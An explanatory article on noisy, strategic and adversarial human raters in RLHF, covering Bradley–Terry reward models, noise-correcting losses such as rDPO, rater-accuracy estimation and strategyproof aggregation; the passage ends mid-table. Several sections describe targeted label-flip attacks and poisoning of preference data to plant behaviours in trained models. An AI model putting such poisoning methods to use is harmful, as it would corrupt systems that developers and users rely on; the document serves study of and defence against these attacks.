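# Strategic, Adversarial and Noisy Raters: Three Models of Bad Feedback in Preference Learning

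## Three kinds of bad feedback and how each is defined

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially large language models, on people's judgements of which output is better. A developer pays raters (also called annotators, labelers or workers) to compare outputs, fits a statistical model to their choices, and then trains the AI system to produce outputs that score highly under that model. The label a rater submits is a report, which may not match what the rater believes or prefers.

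Noisy raters give bad feedback because they are tired, hurried or mistaken. Strategic raters know what they prefer but report something else, because the false report moves the trained system closer to what they want. Adversarial raters try to damage the system or plant a behaviour in it. Each problem has its own literature and defences, and a defence that works well against careless raters may do little against raters who mislead the system on purpose.

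### From comparisons to a reward model

A rater sees a prompt and two outputs, A and B, and picks one. As Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set it out, the record consists of the prompt, the two outputs and one binary label. Many such records go into training a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability

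P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs. Only the difference between them matters, since the same probability equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal rewards give a half. If A leads by 1, raters pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3, about 95%. Fitting the model runs this backwards: the training procedure searches for the rewards that make the whole collection of picks most probable. If 73 of 100 raters choose A over B, the fitted gap comes out close to 1.

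The developer then trains the language model to produce high-reward outputs, usually with a penalty for drifting far from a reference version. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, under the same Bradley–Terry assumption. With either method, bad reports affect the final system. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a proposal for auditing the conditions under which people label, explains that the reward model learns any shift in the raters' choices and that later training against that reward model can amplify the shift.

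A surprising pick is not always a bad report, because two people can read the same pair of answers carefully and choose differently. For this reason, Liu and colleagues hold that preference data typically has no "true label" of the kind a photograph of a cat has. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for such disagreement. When the reward gap is 1, it predicts that 27 raters in 100 will pick the output with the lower reward.

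Fitting one reward model to everyone's picks is also a kind of vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews results showing that the standard fit behaves much like the Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how many others it beats in the voters' rankings. The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many raters' reports into one reward model or policy (the trained system's way of choosing outputs). Raters can influence the result under any rule that uses their reports.

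There are k raters, and each makes n comparisons, so the dataset holds kn labels. The flip rate q is the probability that a noisy label is the reverse of the correct one. The attacker share ε is the largest fraction of raters or labels that a defence assumes an attacker controls. Because each rater makes n comparisons, one attacker among the k raters controls 1/k of the raters and 1/k of the labels. An attacker who breaks into the stored dataset can instead spread the same number of changes across all the raters' labels.

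### What determines a report

**Noisy raters.** A noisy rater makes errors at random, following a fixed distribution. In the simplest version, the rater reverses the correct label with probability q, where "correct" means the label the same rater would have given with full attention. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls the equivalent model for two-class labels random classification noise and sets the flip rate below one half; at one half, the labels would carry no information.

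Liu and colleagues describe carelessness a little differently. Their rater either attends to a comparison and answers from the true preference probability, or does not attend and tosses a fair coin. The coin lands on the correct label half the time, so a rater who ignores a share c of the comparisons has a flip rate of c/2, and the two descriptions agree. Earlier studies they cite found noise above 20% in many preference datasets.

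The aggregation rule appears nowhere in this description. A noisy rater makes the same errors whatever the developer later does with the labels.

A single q, independent from one label to the next, is still a simplification. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that raters' inconsistency leans in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Errors that cancelled out would probably not move averages that far, though part of the shift may come from the removed raters holding different views. Raters who work under the same time pressure may also err together, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that a thousand such labels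 can hold the information of far fewer. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives the similar example of doctors whose prescribing changes over the day as they tire. Tired doctors are biased, but they count as noisy in the terms used here because they are not trying to steer anything.

**Strategic raters.** A strategic rater has a sincere preference about the result and submits whichever report brings the result closest to it. Write f for the aggregation rule and u for the rater's utility, meaning how much the rater likes a given result. The strategic report is the one that maximises

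u( f(own report, everyone else's reports) )

The rule f sits inside the expression, so a change of rule can change the best report.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines strategic raters for pairwise comparisons. Each rater has a true reward function, and an honest rater's labels are drawn from the Bradley–Terry model under that function. A strategic rater labels as though a different reward function were true, chosen so that the final policy scores well on the real one. A method is strategyproof if labelling honestly is always at least as good for the rater as labelling from any other reward function, whatever the other raters submit. The definition has raters misreport their reward function rather than individual labels. This makes sense because honest labels already contain some chance, and a rater who reversed the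 unlucky draws would be removing noise as much as manipulating.

This sort of behaviour is familiar outside AI. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) describes how the fashion chain Zara predicted demand at each shop partly from what the store managers asked for. Popular items were scarce, and many managers misstated the quantities they needed so that the prediction would suit their own shop.

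**Attackers.** An attacker has a limited budget and chooses reports to maximise the learner's loss or to bring the trained model as close as possible to a target behaviour. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the attacker can swap the winner and loser in any set of at most K comparisons, where K = εkn in the notation above. The paper's targeted attacker selects the set that moves training towards a policy the attacker has chosen.

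Diochnos separates noise from poisoning (the deliberate corruption of training data) by how the examples open to corruption are selected. Under noise, chance selects them, and no budget is fixed in advance. A poisoner has a budget and picks the examples. Diochnos also treats an intermediate case, in which chance picks the examples and an adversary then decides whether to flip each one. A learner that looks for the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements needs no more examples to handle this adversary than to handle random flips at the same rate. But a poisoner with a fairly modest budget can drive the same learner to a very bad hypothesis, so the power to choose which examples to corrupt seems to do more harm than the power to choose whether to corrupt them.

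How much corruption a learner can tolerate also depends on what the attacker can change. Learners can cope with random label flips at any rate below one half. The limit is far lower if an adversary can rewrite the examples as well as their labels. A classic theorem by Kearns and Li, which Diochnos re-proves, shows that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 10% once the adversary controls about 9.1% of the examples.

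An attacker with a target and a strategic rater both choose their reports by anticipating how the learning rule will turn them into a result, and the mathematics can be nearly identical. The difference is whether the developer wants to serve the preference behind the report. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the goal to be a policy that maximises the average utility of all the raters, including the rater who lied. Chen and colleagues note that a developer who gets the incentives right can hope for clean data from strategic sources. There is no such hope with someone whose aim is sabotage. Strategic misreporting is therefore usually placed between random and adversarial error. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (2020) calls the assumption of random error "too benign" and the assumption of adversarial error "too pessimistic".

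### Seven raters and one average

Scores make the arithmetic easier to follow than pairwise picks. Suppose seven raters score how cautious a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and the developer takes the mean. The raters want 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9. Each rater likes the result less the further it is from their number in either direction. Economists call these single-peaked preferences. If all seven are honest, the scores add up to 36 and the mean is 5.14.

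For the rater who wants 6, the other six scores add up to 30, so the result is (30 + report) / 7. This rater can therefore move it anywhere between 4.29 and 5.71.

Suppose first that the rater does not bother to think and answers at random. A random score averages 5, so the expected result is 5.0, slightly below the honest figure, though any single result could fall anywhere in the range.

If the rater is strategic, they want the result to be 6. That would take a report of 12, which the scale does not allow, so their best available report is 10. This raises the result to 5.71 and reduces its distance from what the rater wants from 0.86 to 0.29. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) gives the same example of a user who answers 0 or 10 on a ten-point scale to pull an overall rating towards a more moderate opinion. But strategic reports need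 not be extreme. One of the raters who want 5 could lower the honest mean of 5.14 to exactly 5 by reporting 4.

An attacker in the same position wants to move the result as far as possible from the honest 5.14. Reporting 10 would raise it by 0.57, while reporting 0 would lower it by 0.86, so the attacker reports 0 and the result falls to 4.29. Here ε is one seventh, or about 14%.

The developer sees only the scores, which don't show why a rater submitted a 10. A rater who picks whole numbers at random will submit a 10 one time in eleven, a strategic rater will submit it on purpose, and someone else might sincerely want a 10. Looking for outliers doesn't help much. With the strategic report included, the scores are 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 9 and 10, and the honest 9 looks almost as unusual as the dishonest 10.

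Adversarial labels can also look like honest mistakes. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) gives sample labels for pictures of digits from seven good-faith labelers and three adversarial ones. The adversaries submitted the label they thought second most likely to be right, because it would confuse the learner most, and their labels matched mistakes that the good-faith labelers made on their own.

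### Changing the rule

The definitions suggest a test in which researchers change the aggregation rule, make sure the raters know about it, and see whether the reports change and in whose favour.

Suppose the developer now drops the lowest of the seven scores and averages the other six. A careless rater keeps scattering scores as before. The strategic rater no longer needs to report a 10, because the rule drops the 3 and a 9 brings the average of the rest to exactly 6. If the attacker reports a 0, the rule drops it and the average is 5.0, only half a point from the new honest result. A 10 does more damage, so the attacker switches from 0 to 10.

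| The rater who wants 6 is | Report under the mean | Result | Report when the lowest score drops out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | 6 | 5.14 | 6 | 5.50 |
| noisy | random | 5.0 on average | random | about 5.4 on average |
| strategic | 10 | 5.71 | 9 | 6.00 |
| an attacker | 0 | 4.29 | 10 | 6.17 |

A strategic rater would report 10 under one rule and an attacker would report 10 under the other, which is a reason to track how reports change as well as their values. The median is the standard example of a rule under which a rater with single-peaked preferences gains nothing by misreporting.

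Something similar holds for pairwise comparisons. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares raters whose picks have the usual Bradley–Terry randomness with raters who always pick the same way. A rater with random picks can steer the policy by adjusting the probabilities of those picks. Without the randomness, a rater can change only which output wins, not how strongly, and RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule. A rater may therefore have a reason to lie in the first setting but not in the second, even with the same preferences.

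The test has limits. An and Du describe annotators as strategic agents "once they understand the aggregation rule", so a strategic rater who has not heard about a change will not respond to it. To judge whom the changed reports favour, the developer needs some idea of what each rater wants, which is usually what the reports were meant to reveal. A new rule may also come with new instructions or a new interface, which can change a noisy rater's answers too.

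### What papers mean by "strategic" and "corrupted"

The word "strategic" has two meanings in this literature. Hao and Duan, and Kleine Buening and colleagues, use it for a rater who cares about the result. In *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014) use it for a worker who cares about pay and effort, and who chooses an effort level e to maximise expected payment minus e. More effort reduces the variance of the worker's estimate, but the estimate is unbiased at every effort level, and the worker doesn't care whether it comes out high or low. Cai and colleagues contrast this with other research in which effort does not reduce the data providers' payoff and the providers want to bias the outcome in favour of their own data.

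Here, a payment-seeking rater is one who cares about pay. Such a rater would react to a new pay scheme but not to a new aggregation rule. In the seven-rater example, someone who wants 6 but collects the same fee for any score might answer at random to save effort. The expected result would be 5.0, the same as with carelessness. The remedy differs because better pay terms can change this rater's behaviour but cannot correct an honest misunderstanding.

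Other labels are also used inconsistently. Liu and colleagues, who model raters that save effort, write that Hao and Duan's raters misreport "adversarially", although those raters only want the result to match their own opinion. The rater's formal goal also varies among authors who agree that raters care about the result. Hao and Duan assume that a rater wants as much weight as possible in the running average over many rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a rater cares about the final policy and not the intermediate estimates, which seems closer to why someone would lie.

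Papers on corruption often go the other way and put error and attack under one heading. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that someone inspects the dataset and alters up to a fraction ε of its entries at will, and they offer this as a model of either an attack or noisy preferences. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each comparison, so that the probability of preferring A becomes

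1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + δ)))

For most comparisons, δ is zero and the ordinary model holds. When δ is large and negative, the rater will very likely pick B even if A is better. The formula is the same whether the cause is prejudice, lack of training or malice.

Grouping them makes sense because a guarantee that holds against the worst possible changes to 10% of the labels also holds if that 10% are innocent mistakes, so the developer does not need to know which it is. However, the single fraction leaves out information that the other defences depend on. A random score, a strategic 10 and an attacker's 0 each count as one corrupted report out of seven, although only the random score would stay the same under a new rule. The fraction may also be large, because even if attackers are few, every rater with an opinion has a possible motive to distort a report. If four of the seven do so, more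 than half of the data is corrupt by this definition.

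## How careless and mistaken ratings are modelled and corrected

Because noisy raters do not react to the aggregation rule, the developer can treat their errors as a property of the data, estimate how common they are, and correct for their average effect. The simplest model uses one error rate for the whole dataset. More detailed models assign each rater an accuracy, allow a higher error rate on hard comparisons, or estimate the chance that each label is wrong. These models are useful only if there is enough data to estimate their extra parameters.

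### One flip rate for all labels

Suppose 60% of raters truly prefer output A to output B, and every label has a 20% chance of coming out reversed. Of the 60% who prefer A, four fifths report A, which is 48% of all raters. Of the 40% who prefer B, one fifth report A by mistake, which adds 8%. The developer sees 56% for A. If p is the true share and s the reported share, then s = (1 − q)p + q(1 − p), and solving for p gives

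p = (s − q) / (1 − 2q)

Here that is (0.56 − 0.2) / 0.6, which recovers the 60%.

If raters flip their labels at a rate below one half, the share preferring each output moves towards 50% without crossing it. With enough labels, the right output still wins, but by a smaller margin. The estimated reward gaps also shrink. At a flip rate of q = 0.2, a Bradley–Terry fit estimates a true reward gap of 1 as about 0.57, and a gap of 3 as about 1.2. No estimated gap can exceed 1.39, because raters never report preferring any output more than 80% of the time. When the developer then trains the language model, the penalty for drifting from the reference version has more influence relative to the smaller reward gaps.

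Most preference datasets have one label per comparison and not a share, so the correction has to go into the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the loss on a label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. Write L for the loss on the correct label and L′ for the loss on its reverse. The developer sees only the reported label, and gives weight u to the loss on that label and weight v to the loss on its reverse. With probability 1 − q the report is correct and the total is uL + vL′. With probability q it is wrong and the total is uL′ + vL. The average equals L, the loss on clean data, if

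(1 − q)u + qv = 1 and qu + (1 − q)v = 0

Solving these gives u = (1 − q)/(1 − 2q) and v = −q/(1 − 2q), so

corrected loss = ((1 − q) × loss on the label − q × loss on the reversed label) / (1 − 2q)

When q = 0.2, the weights are about 1.33 and −0.33. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) built this correction into direct preference optimisation and called the result rDPO.

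An older heuristic, label smoothing, adds the loss on the reversed label, whereas rDPO subtracts it. This stops the model from becoming too confident, but it moves the estimate the wrong way, toward 50%. In the example above, smoothing with q = 0.2 turns the reported 56% into 53.6%.

The correction becomes less accurate as q approaches one half, because the denominator 1 − 2q approaches zero. With 1,000 labels, chance alone typically moves a reported share by about 1.6 percentage points. At q = 0.2, dividing by 0.6 raises this error to a tolerable 2.6 points. At q = 0.45, the denominator is 0.1 and the error grows to 16 points, enough to hide a 60–40 preference. At q = 0.5, every true share produces the same reported 50%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved an error bound for rDPO with the same dependence on q. It grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2q) and shrinks with the square root of the number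 of labels. To match the bound for clean data, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels at q = 0.2, 25 times as many at 0.4 and 100 times as many at 0.45.

Even at moderate flip rates, the correction is right only on average. If the model strongly contradicts a label, rDPO gives that label more pull than ordinary training would, and relies on other labels to cancel the excess. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, put the flips into the model's predictions instead. Their loss is, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of

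(1 − q) × P(label) + q × P(reversed label)

where P is the probability under the model without flips. A label that the model strongly contradicts then has almost no pull, since the formula already allows for a flip.

### Choosing the flip rate

Both corrections need a value for q, which cannot be read directly from the labels. A reported 56% could come from a true 60% with q = 0.2, or from a true 80% with q = 0.4. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume q is known in their proofs. In practice, they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on data held back from training. Wang and colleagues also tune q. They prove that their loss still has the right solution if the developer sets q too high, which would make overestimating it safe.

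That proof assumes that without noise the better output would win every time. Where people's actual preferences split 60–40, overestimating the error rate makes the preference look stronger than it is, though the same output still wins. If the true error rate is 0.2 and the developer assumes 0.4, the formula turns the reported 56% into 80% instead of 60%.

Raters often disagree, and their disagreement looks like an obvious way to estimate q. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which raters legitimately disagreed on more than 30% of preference examples. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collected earlier figures for how often labels differed from a reference answer. The rates were 19 to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots,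 and 15 to 34% for AI judges on the same questions.

Individual raters are also inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a conflict when the two scores were at least 15 points apart. The median rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of their pairs in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, and on roughly a third in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful content. Some of those gaps may be deliberate, since the prompts were not identical, but inconsistency this common is hard to blame on a few bad raters.

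None of these figures is an error rate, because raters can disagree without making mistakes. If everyone agrees on the better answer but each label flips with probability 0.2, two raters will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). They will disagree just as often if they never make a mistake but are drawn from a population that splits 80–20. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that ambiguous wording also causes honest disagreement. Experts disagree honestly too, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental-health experts to different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. A developer who sets q from raw disagreement will therefore tend to set it too high and exaggerate the majority's preference.

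### A separate accuracy for each rater

A model with a single flip rate assumes that careful and hurried raters make mistakes equally often. The standard way to separate them comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which estimates how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when the true answers are unknown.

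Their model gives each rater a table of probabilities, which later authors call a confusion matrix. For each possible true answer, the table lists the probability that the rater will report each label. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a perfect rater's table as having ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table can also record a rater's bias, such as often labelling harmless answers harmful but rarely the reverse.

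The difficulty is circular. With the true answers, the developer could count each rater's mistakes, and with the raters' accuracies, the developer could work out the likely answers. Dawid and Skene alternate between the two, using a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. Start with a guess at the true answers, often the majority vote, and use it to estimate each rater's table.
2. For each item, calculate how probable each answer is. Take the overall frequency of that answer and multiply it by the chance that each rater would have given the label they gave if it were true. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
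3. Re-estimate the overall frequencies and every rater's table, counting each item in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose three raters have accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60%, and A and B are equally common as true answers. The most accurate rater reports A and the other two report B. If A is right, the probability of these labels is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. If B is right, the probability is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. The probability of A is therefore 0.108 / 0.150, or 72%, although the majority voted for B. In the next round, this item counts as 0.72 of a correct answer for the first rater and 0.28 of a correct answer for each of the other two.

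*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) applies the method to labels from several language models. The paper recommends it when annotators label the same items and have different error patterns, a case in which it outperforms majority voting.

The method needs a lot of data, because a seven-level scale requires 42 free parameters per rater and raters have to label many of the same items. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) points out that the quality of the solution EM reaches is hard to guarantee, because the problem can have several local optima, though Dawid and Skene called EM "slow but sure". If A and B are equally common, reversing every estimated true answer and replacing each accuracy with one minus itself also fits the labels equally well. Starting from the majority vote usually avoids this reversed solution, assuming most raters are right more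 often than not.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. If many raters prefer longer responses, better or not, the procedure will raise their estimated accuracy because they agree with each other, and lower that of the few who read more carefully.

### Harder and easier comparisons

Dawid and Skene's model also ignores how hard each item is, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes. A rater who happens to receive the hardest comparisons will look careless. A later model called GLAD gives each rater an ability a and each item an easiness b, and sets

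P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ab))

A rater with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of easiness 1, but only 55% of the time on an item of easiness 0.1. A rater with negative ability does worse than chance.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters pick the better output more reliably when the reward gap is large. But a large gap does not always make a comparison easy. One answer may be far better because it is factually correct, and a rater without the relevant knowledge won't notice. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* argues that this is a major reason why reward models often put too much weight on length and on agreement with the user, and too little on factual correctness. The paper adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula for how well a rater's feedback is expected to match that rater's own values. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable,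 the adjusted models put more weight on factual correctness. The adjustment requires the developer to know something about the raters' knowledge, which the labels alone may not reveal.

### Learned trust weights

Preference datasets often have too little overlap between raters for Dawid and Skene's method. If each comparison has one label, there is nobody to check that label against. A shared reward model can supply the missing link, because every rater's labels have to fit the same rewards. Hosseini and colleagues use this in TriTrust-PBRL, a method for training simulated robots from comparisons of their movements. Each rater gets a trust weight t, which multiplies the reward difference:

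P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t(r(A) − r(B))))

With t = 1, the model is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With t = 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either output, and with a negative t, the rater tends to pick the worse one. Training adjusts the weights and the rewards together.

The gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, explains where the weights end up. After each label, t changes in proportion to

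(label − predicted probability of A) × (r(A) − r(B))

where the label is 1 if the rater picked A and 0 if the rater picked B. Suppose A leads by 2 and t starts near zero, so the predicted probability is about one half. A reliable rater picks A, the change is (1 − 0.5) × 2 = +1, and t rises. A rater who reverses every preference picks B, the change is (0 − 0.5) × 2 = −1, and t falls below zero. A rater who picks at random produces +1 and −1 equally often, so t stays where it is. If such a rater's weight drifted up to 0.5, the predicted probability would be 0.73 and the average change would be −0.46, which would push t back towards zero.

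The same weight multiplies the rater's effect on the rewards, so random raters have little influence. When a rater with negative trust reports preferring B to A, the reward of A goes up. TriTrust-PBRL therefore gets information from these labels, which filtering would throw away.

But the formula has the same symmetry as Dawid and Skene's. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust weight leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the labels cannot show which raters are reliable and which give reversed answers. Hosseini and colleagues state that the method is robust when most raters are reliable. All the weights start at the same small positive number, so the reward model first follows whichever group supplies the stronger signal, and the weights then adjust to fit that model.

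The experiments used simulated raters. With three reliable raters and one who reversed every label, TriTrust-PBRL performed almost as well as training on the true reward in a task of sweeping an object into a target area. PEBBLE, a standard method that weights all raters equally, failed to learn the task. The four raters labelled entirely different comparisons, although the proof that the weights can be recovered requires some overlap. Another experiment used five raters and a walking robot, and varied the number of comparisons. The table gives the robot's final reward for some of the mixtures of raters.

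| Reliable | Random | Reversing | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 891 | 924 | 938 | 943 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 65 | 112 | 945 | 954 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 381 | 272 | 314 | 942 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 197 | 197 | 829 | 66 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 36 | 28 | 17 | 14 |

With three reliable raters and two who reversed every answer, the method recovered fully but needed thousands of comparisons. It also eventually succeeded with two reliable raters and three random ones. With two reliable raters, two random ones and one who reversed every answer, it did well at 5,000 comparisons but collapsed at 10,000, even though the reliable raters outnumbered the one reversing answers. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward model can misdirect later data collection.

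These raters were also simpler than real ones. Each was reliable, random or reversed on every comparison, but a real rater may judge clear cases carefully and guess on close ones, which a single weight cannot describe. The method also assumes that all raters are judging against the same goal. This is reasonable for a walking robot, but where raters' values differ, the method could give a negative weight to someone who sincerely disagrees with the others.

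### Suspecting individual labels

Even a good rater sometimes makes a bad mistake, so some methods look for suspicious labels instead of suspicious raters. R3M, a method by Bukharin and colleagues, fits the extra term δ in their Bradley–Terry formula separately for each comparison and adds a penalty of λ for each unit of δ, where λ is between 0 and 1. The penalty keeps δ at zero for any label to which the reward model already gives a probability above 1 − λ. For any other label, δ rises until the probability reaches exactly 1 − λ. This limits how strongly a single label can influence the rewards.

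In simulated robot control, R3M beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 combinations of task, error type and error rate. Its theoretical guarantee holds only if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset, so it does not apply if, for example, 20% of labels are wrong at every dataset size.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) presents a method for labels with a steady error rate. It gives every comparison a reliability weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means the label counts as usual, one half means it carries no information, and 0 means training uses the opposite label. The method first trains with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weights of the labels that the trained model clearly contradicts, and repeats. A penalty on low weights keeps most weights at exactly 1.

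Luo and colleagues also calculated how well any such method could detect flipped labels. If a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, someone who knows the true rewards exactly but sees only that label will still make errors. Their lowest possible error rate equals the Bradley–Terry probability that an honest rater picks the lower-reward output, which is 27% for a reward gap of 1 and about 5% for a gap of 3. These errors remain because one label can't distinguish an unusual honest choice from a mistake. Collecting several labels for the same comparison would help, but collecting more comparisons would not.

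### How much damage noise does

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of how noisy preference labels affect language model training in 2024. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, corrupted 5% to 50% of its labels, and trained a small language model on them for two tasks, summarising posts and answering users. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%.

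They also compared three kinds of error: labels that flipped at random, labels that flipped more often when the two outputs were close in quality, and random error in the scores before the comparison. At the same overall error rate, all three did similar harm. None of them favoured a particular kind of answer, so the finding does not extend to errors that do.

Results from 2026 show that corrections help, though the size of the benefit varies between experiments. Wang and colleagues flipped additional labels in a dataset of helpful dialogues, trained a model with 3 billion parameters, and had GPT-5 compare its answers with those of the starting model. Ordinary DPO won 85.4% of comparisons with no added flips, 80.4% with 20% and 69.8% with 40%. At the same noise levels, rDPO won 88.0%, 89.3% and 84.4%, and their own correction won 90.8%, 90.4% and 85.6%. Added flips also made reward models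 less reliable. In one case, choosing the best of 20 answers with a reward model trained on 40% added flips won 43.9% of the time, which was worse than not choosing at all. Their correction raised that to 58.2%.

Luo and colleagues used a stricter test. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 comparisons, some with flipped labels. They then measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of the same model trained by DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the flips did no net harm.

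| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing, given the true rate | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO, given the true rate | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

At 30% flips, rDPO recovered only about a third of the loss even when given the correct flip rate. Label smoothing made things worse, as expected from the arithmetic above. The last two methods, which adjust each comparison separately, beat training on the original labels at every flip rate.

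The reliability-weighted method detected only 30 to 31% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged 11 to 13% of the others. When one label in ten was flipped, most of its flags were false alarms. PLC-DPO, an earlier 2026 method, scored just as well, even though it spread its corrections across flipped and unflipped labels in proportion to their numbers, which is no better than chance. Both methods also slightly outperformed ordinary DPO when the researchers had flipped no labels. Much of the benefit probably comes from training less aggressively on labels that the model contradicts, whether or not those labels are wrong. A good score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method can identify bad labels, let alone bad raters.

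The kind of error matters more when raters use a graded scale. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better) and tested two kinds of error. Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 0.843 to 0.757, and replacing all of them lowered it to 0.532, close to guessing. Moving labels by one level barely changed accuracy, which was 0.846 even when every label was moved.

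Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-level moves "systematic" and compare them to raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. However, each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors had no overall bias. A one-level move can also only change the strength of a preference or make it a tie, not reverse it. Random replacement does reverse some preferences. A random label has a three-in-seven chance of favouring the wrong response, so replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of the clear preferences. Gao and colleagues found modest losses at reversal rates in this range.

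Luo and colleagues tested biased errors in simulations where the correct answer was known. They measured the angle between the true and estimated directions of preference, where zero is perfect. When label flips were random, ordinary DPO had an average angle of 0.383. When flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, as they might if formatting swayed raters, the angle rose to 0.591. Correcting for a flip rate left it at 0.592, because that correction rescales the rewards without changing their direction. The reliability-weighted method did best, at 0.566, compared with 0.153 for training on the correct labels.

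## Raters who misreport to get the result they want

Strategic raters adapt their errors to the aggregation rule, so an error rate that holds under one rule may not hold under another. A developer can look for a rule under which honest labelling is each rater's best option, instead of correcting the labels. Economists and voting theorists have studied such rules since the 1970s, and many of their findings, including the negative results, also apply to preference learning.

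### What a strategyproof method guarantees

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe every output by d numbers called features, which might measure detail or warmth. Each rater has a weight for every feature. A rater's reward for an output is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for it, so a rater with weights (2, −1) gives an output with features (3, 1) a reward of 5. The rater's utility from a policy is the average reward of the policy's outputs, and welfare is the average utility of all k raters.

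Each rater labels n comparisons, and strategyproofness becomes a condition on the weights behind the labels. For every rater and every set of false weights,

expected utility from labelling with the true weights ≥ expected utility from labelling with the false weights

The expectation averages over the luck in the rater's own labels. Because the inequality holds whatever the other raters submit, nobody has to guess what they are doing before deciding to be honest. An approximate version lets a rater gain a little by lying, up to some amount g:

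expected utility from the true weights ≥ expected utility from the false weights − g

If g is small enough, working out a useful lie is probably not worth the effort.

The definition requires a lying rater to choose false weights for the whole batch, because a rater who edits single labels could be correcting noise. Suppose a rater compares ten pairs, each with a true reward gap of 1 in favour of A. On average the rater picks A about seven times, but by chance it might be only five, and the fitted gap would then be zero. If the rater changed two labels from B to A, the fitted gap would be 0.85, much closer to the truth. Excluding such corrections means that the definition also doesn't cover a rater who lies on a few chosen comparisons in a way that fits no set of weights.

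### How one rater changes the result

Suppose two raters judge outputs on detail and warmth. Rater 1 cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 cares only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). The policy can produce output a or output b.

| | Output a | Output b |
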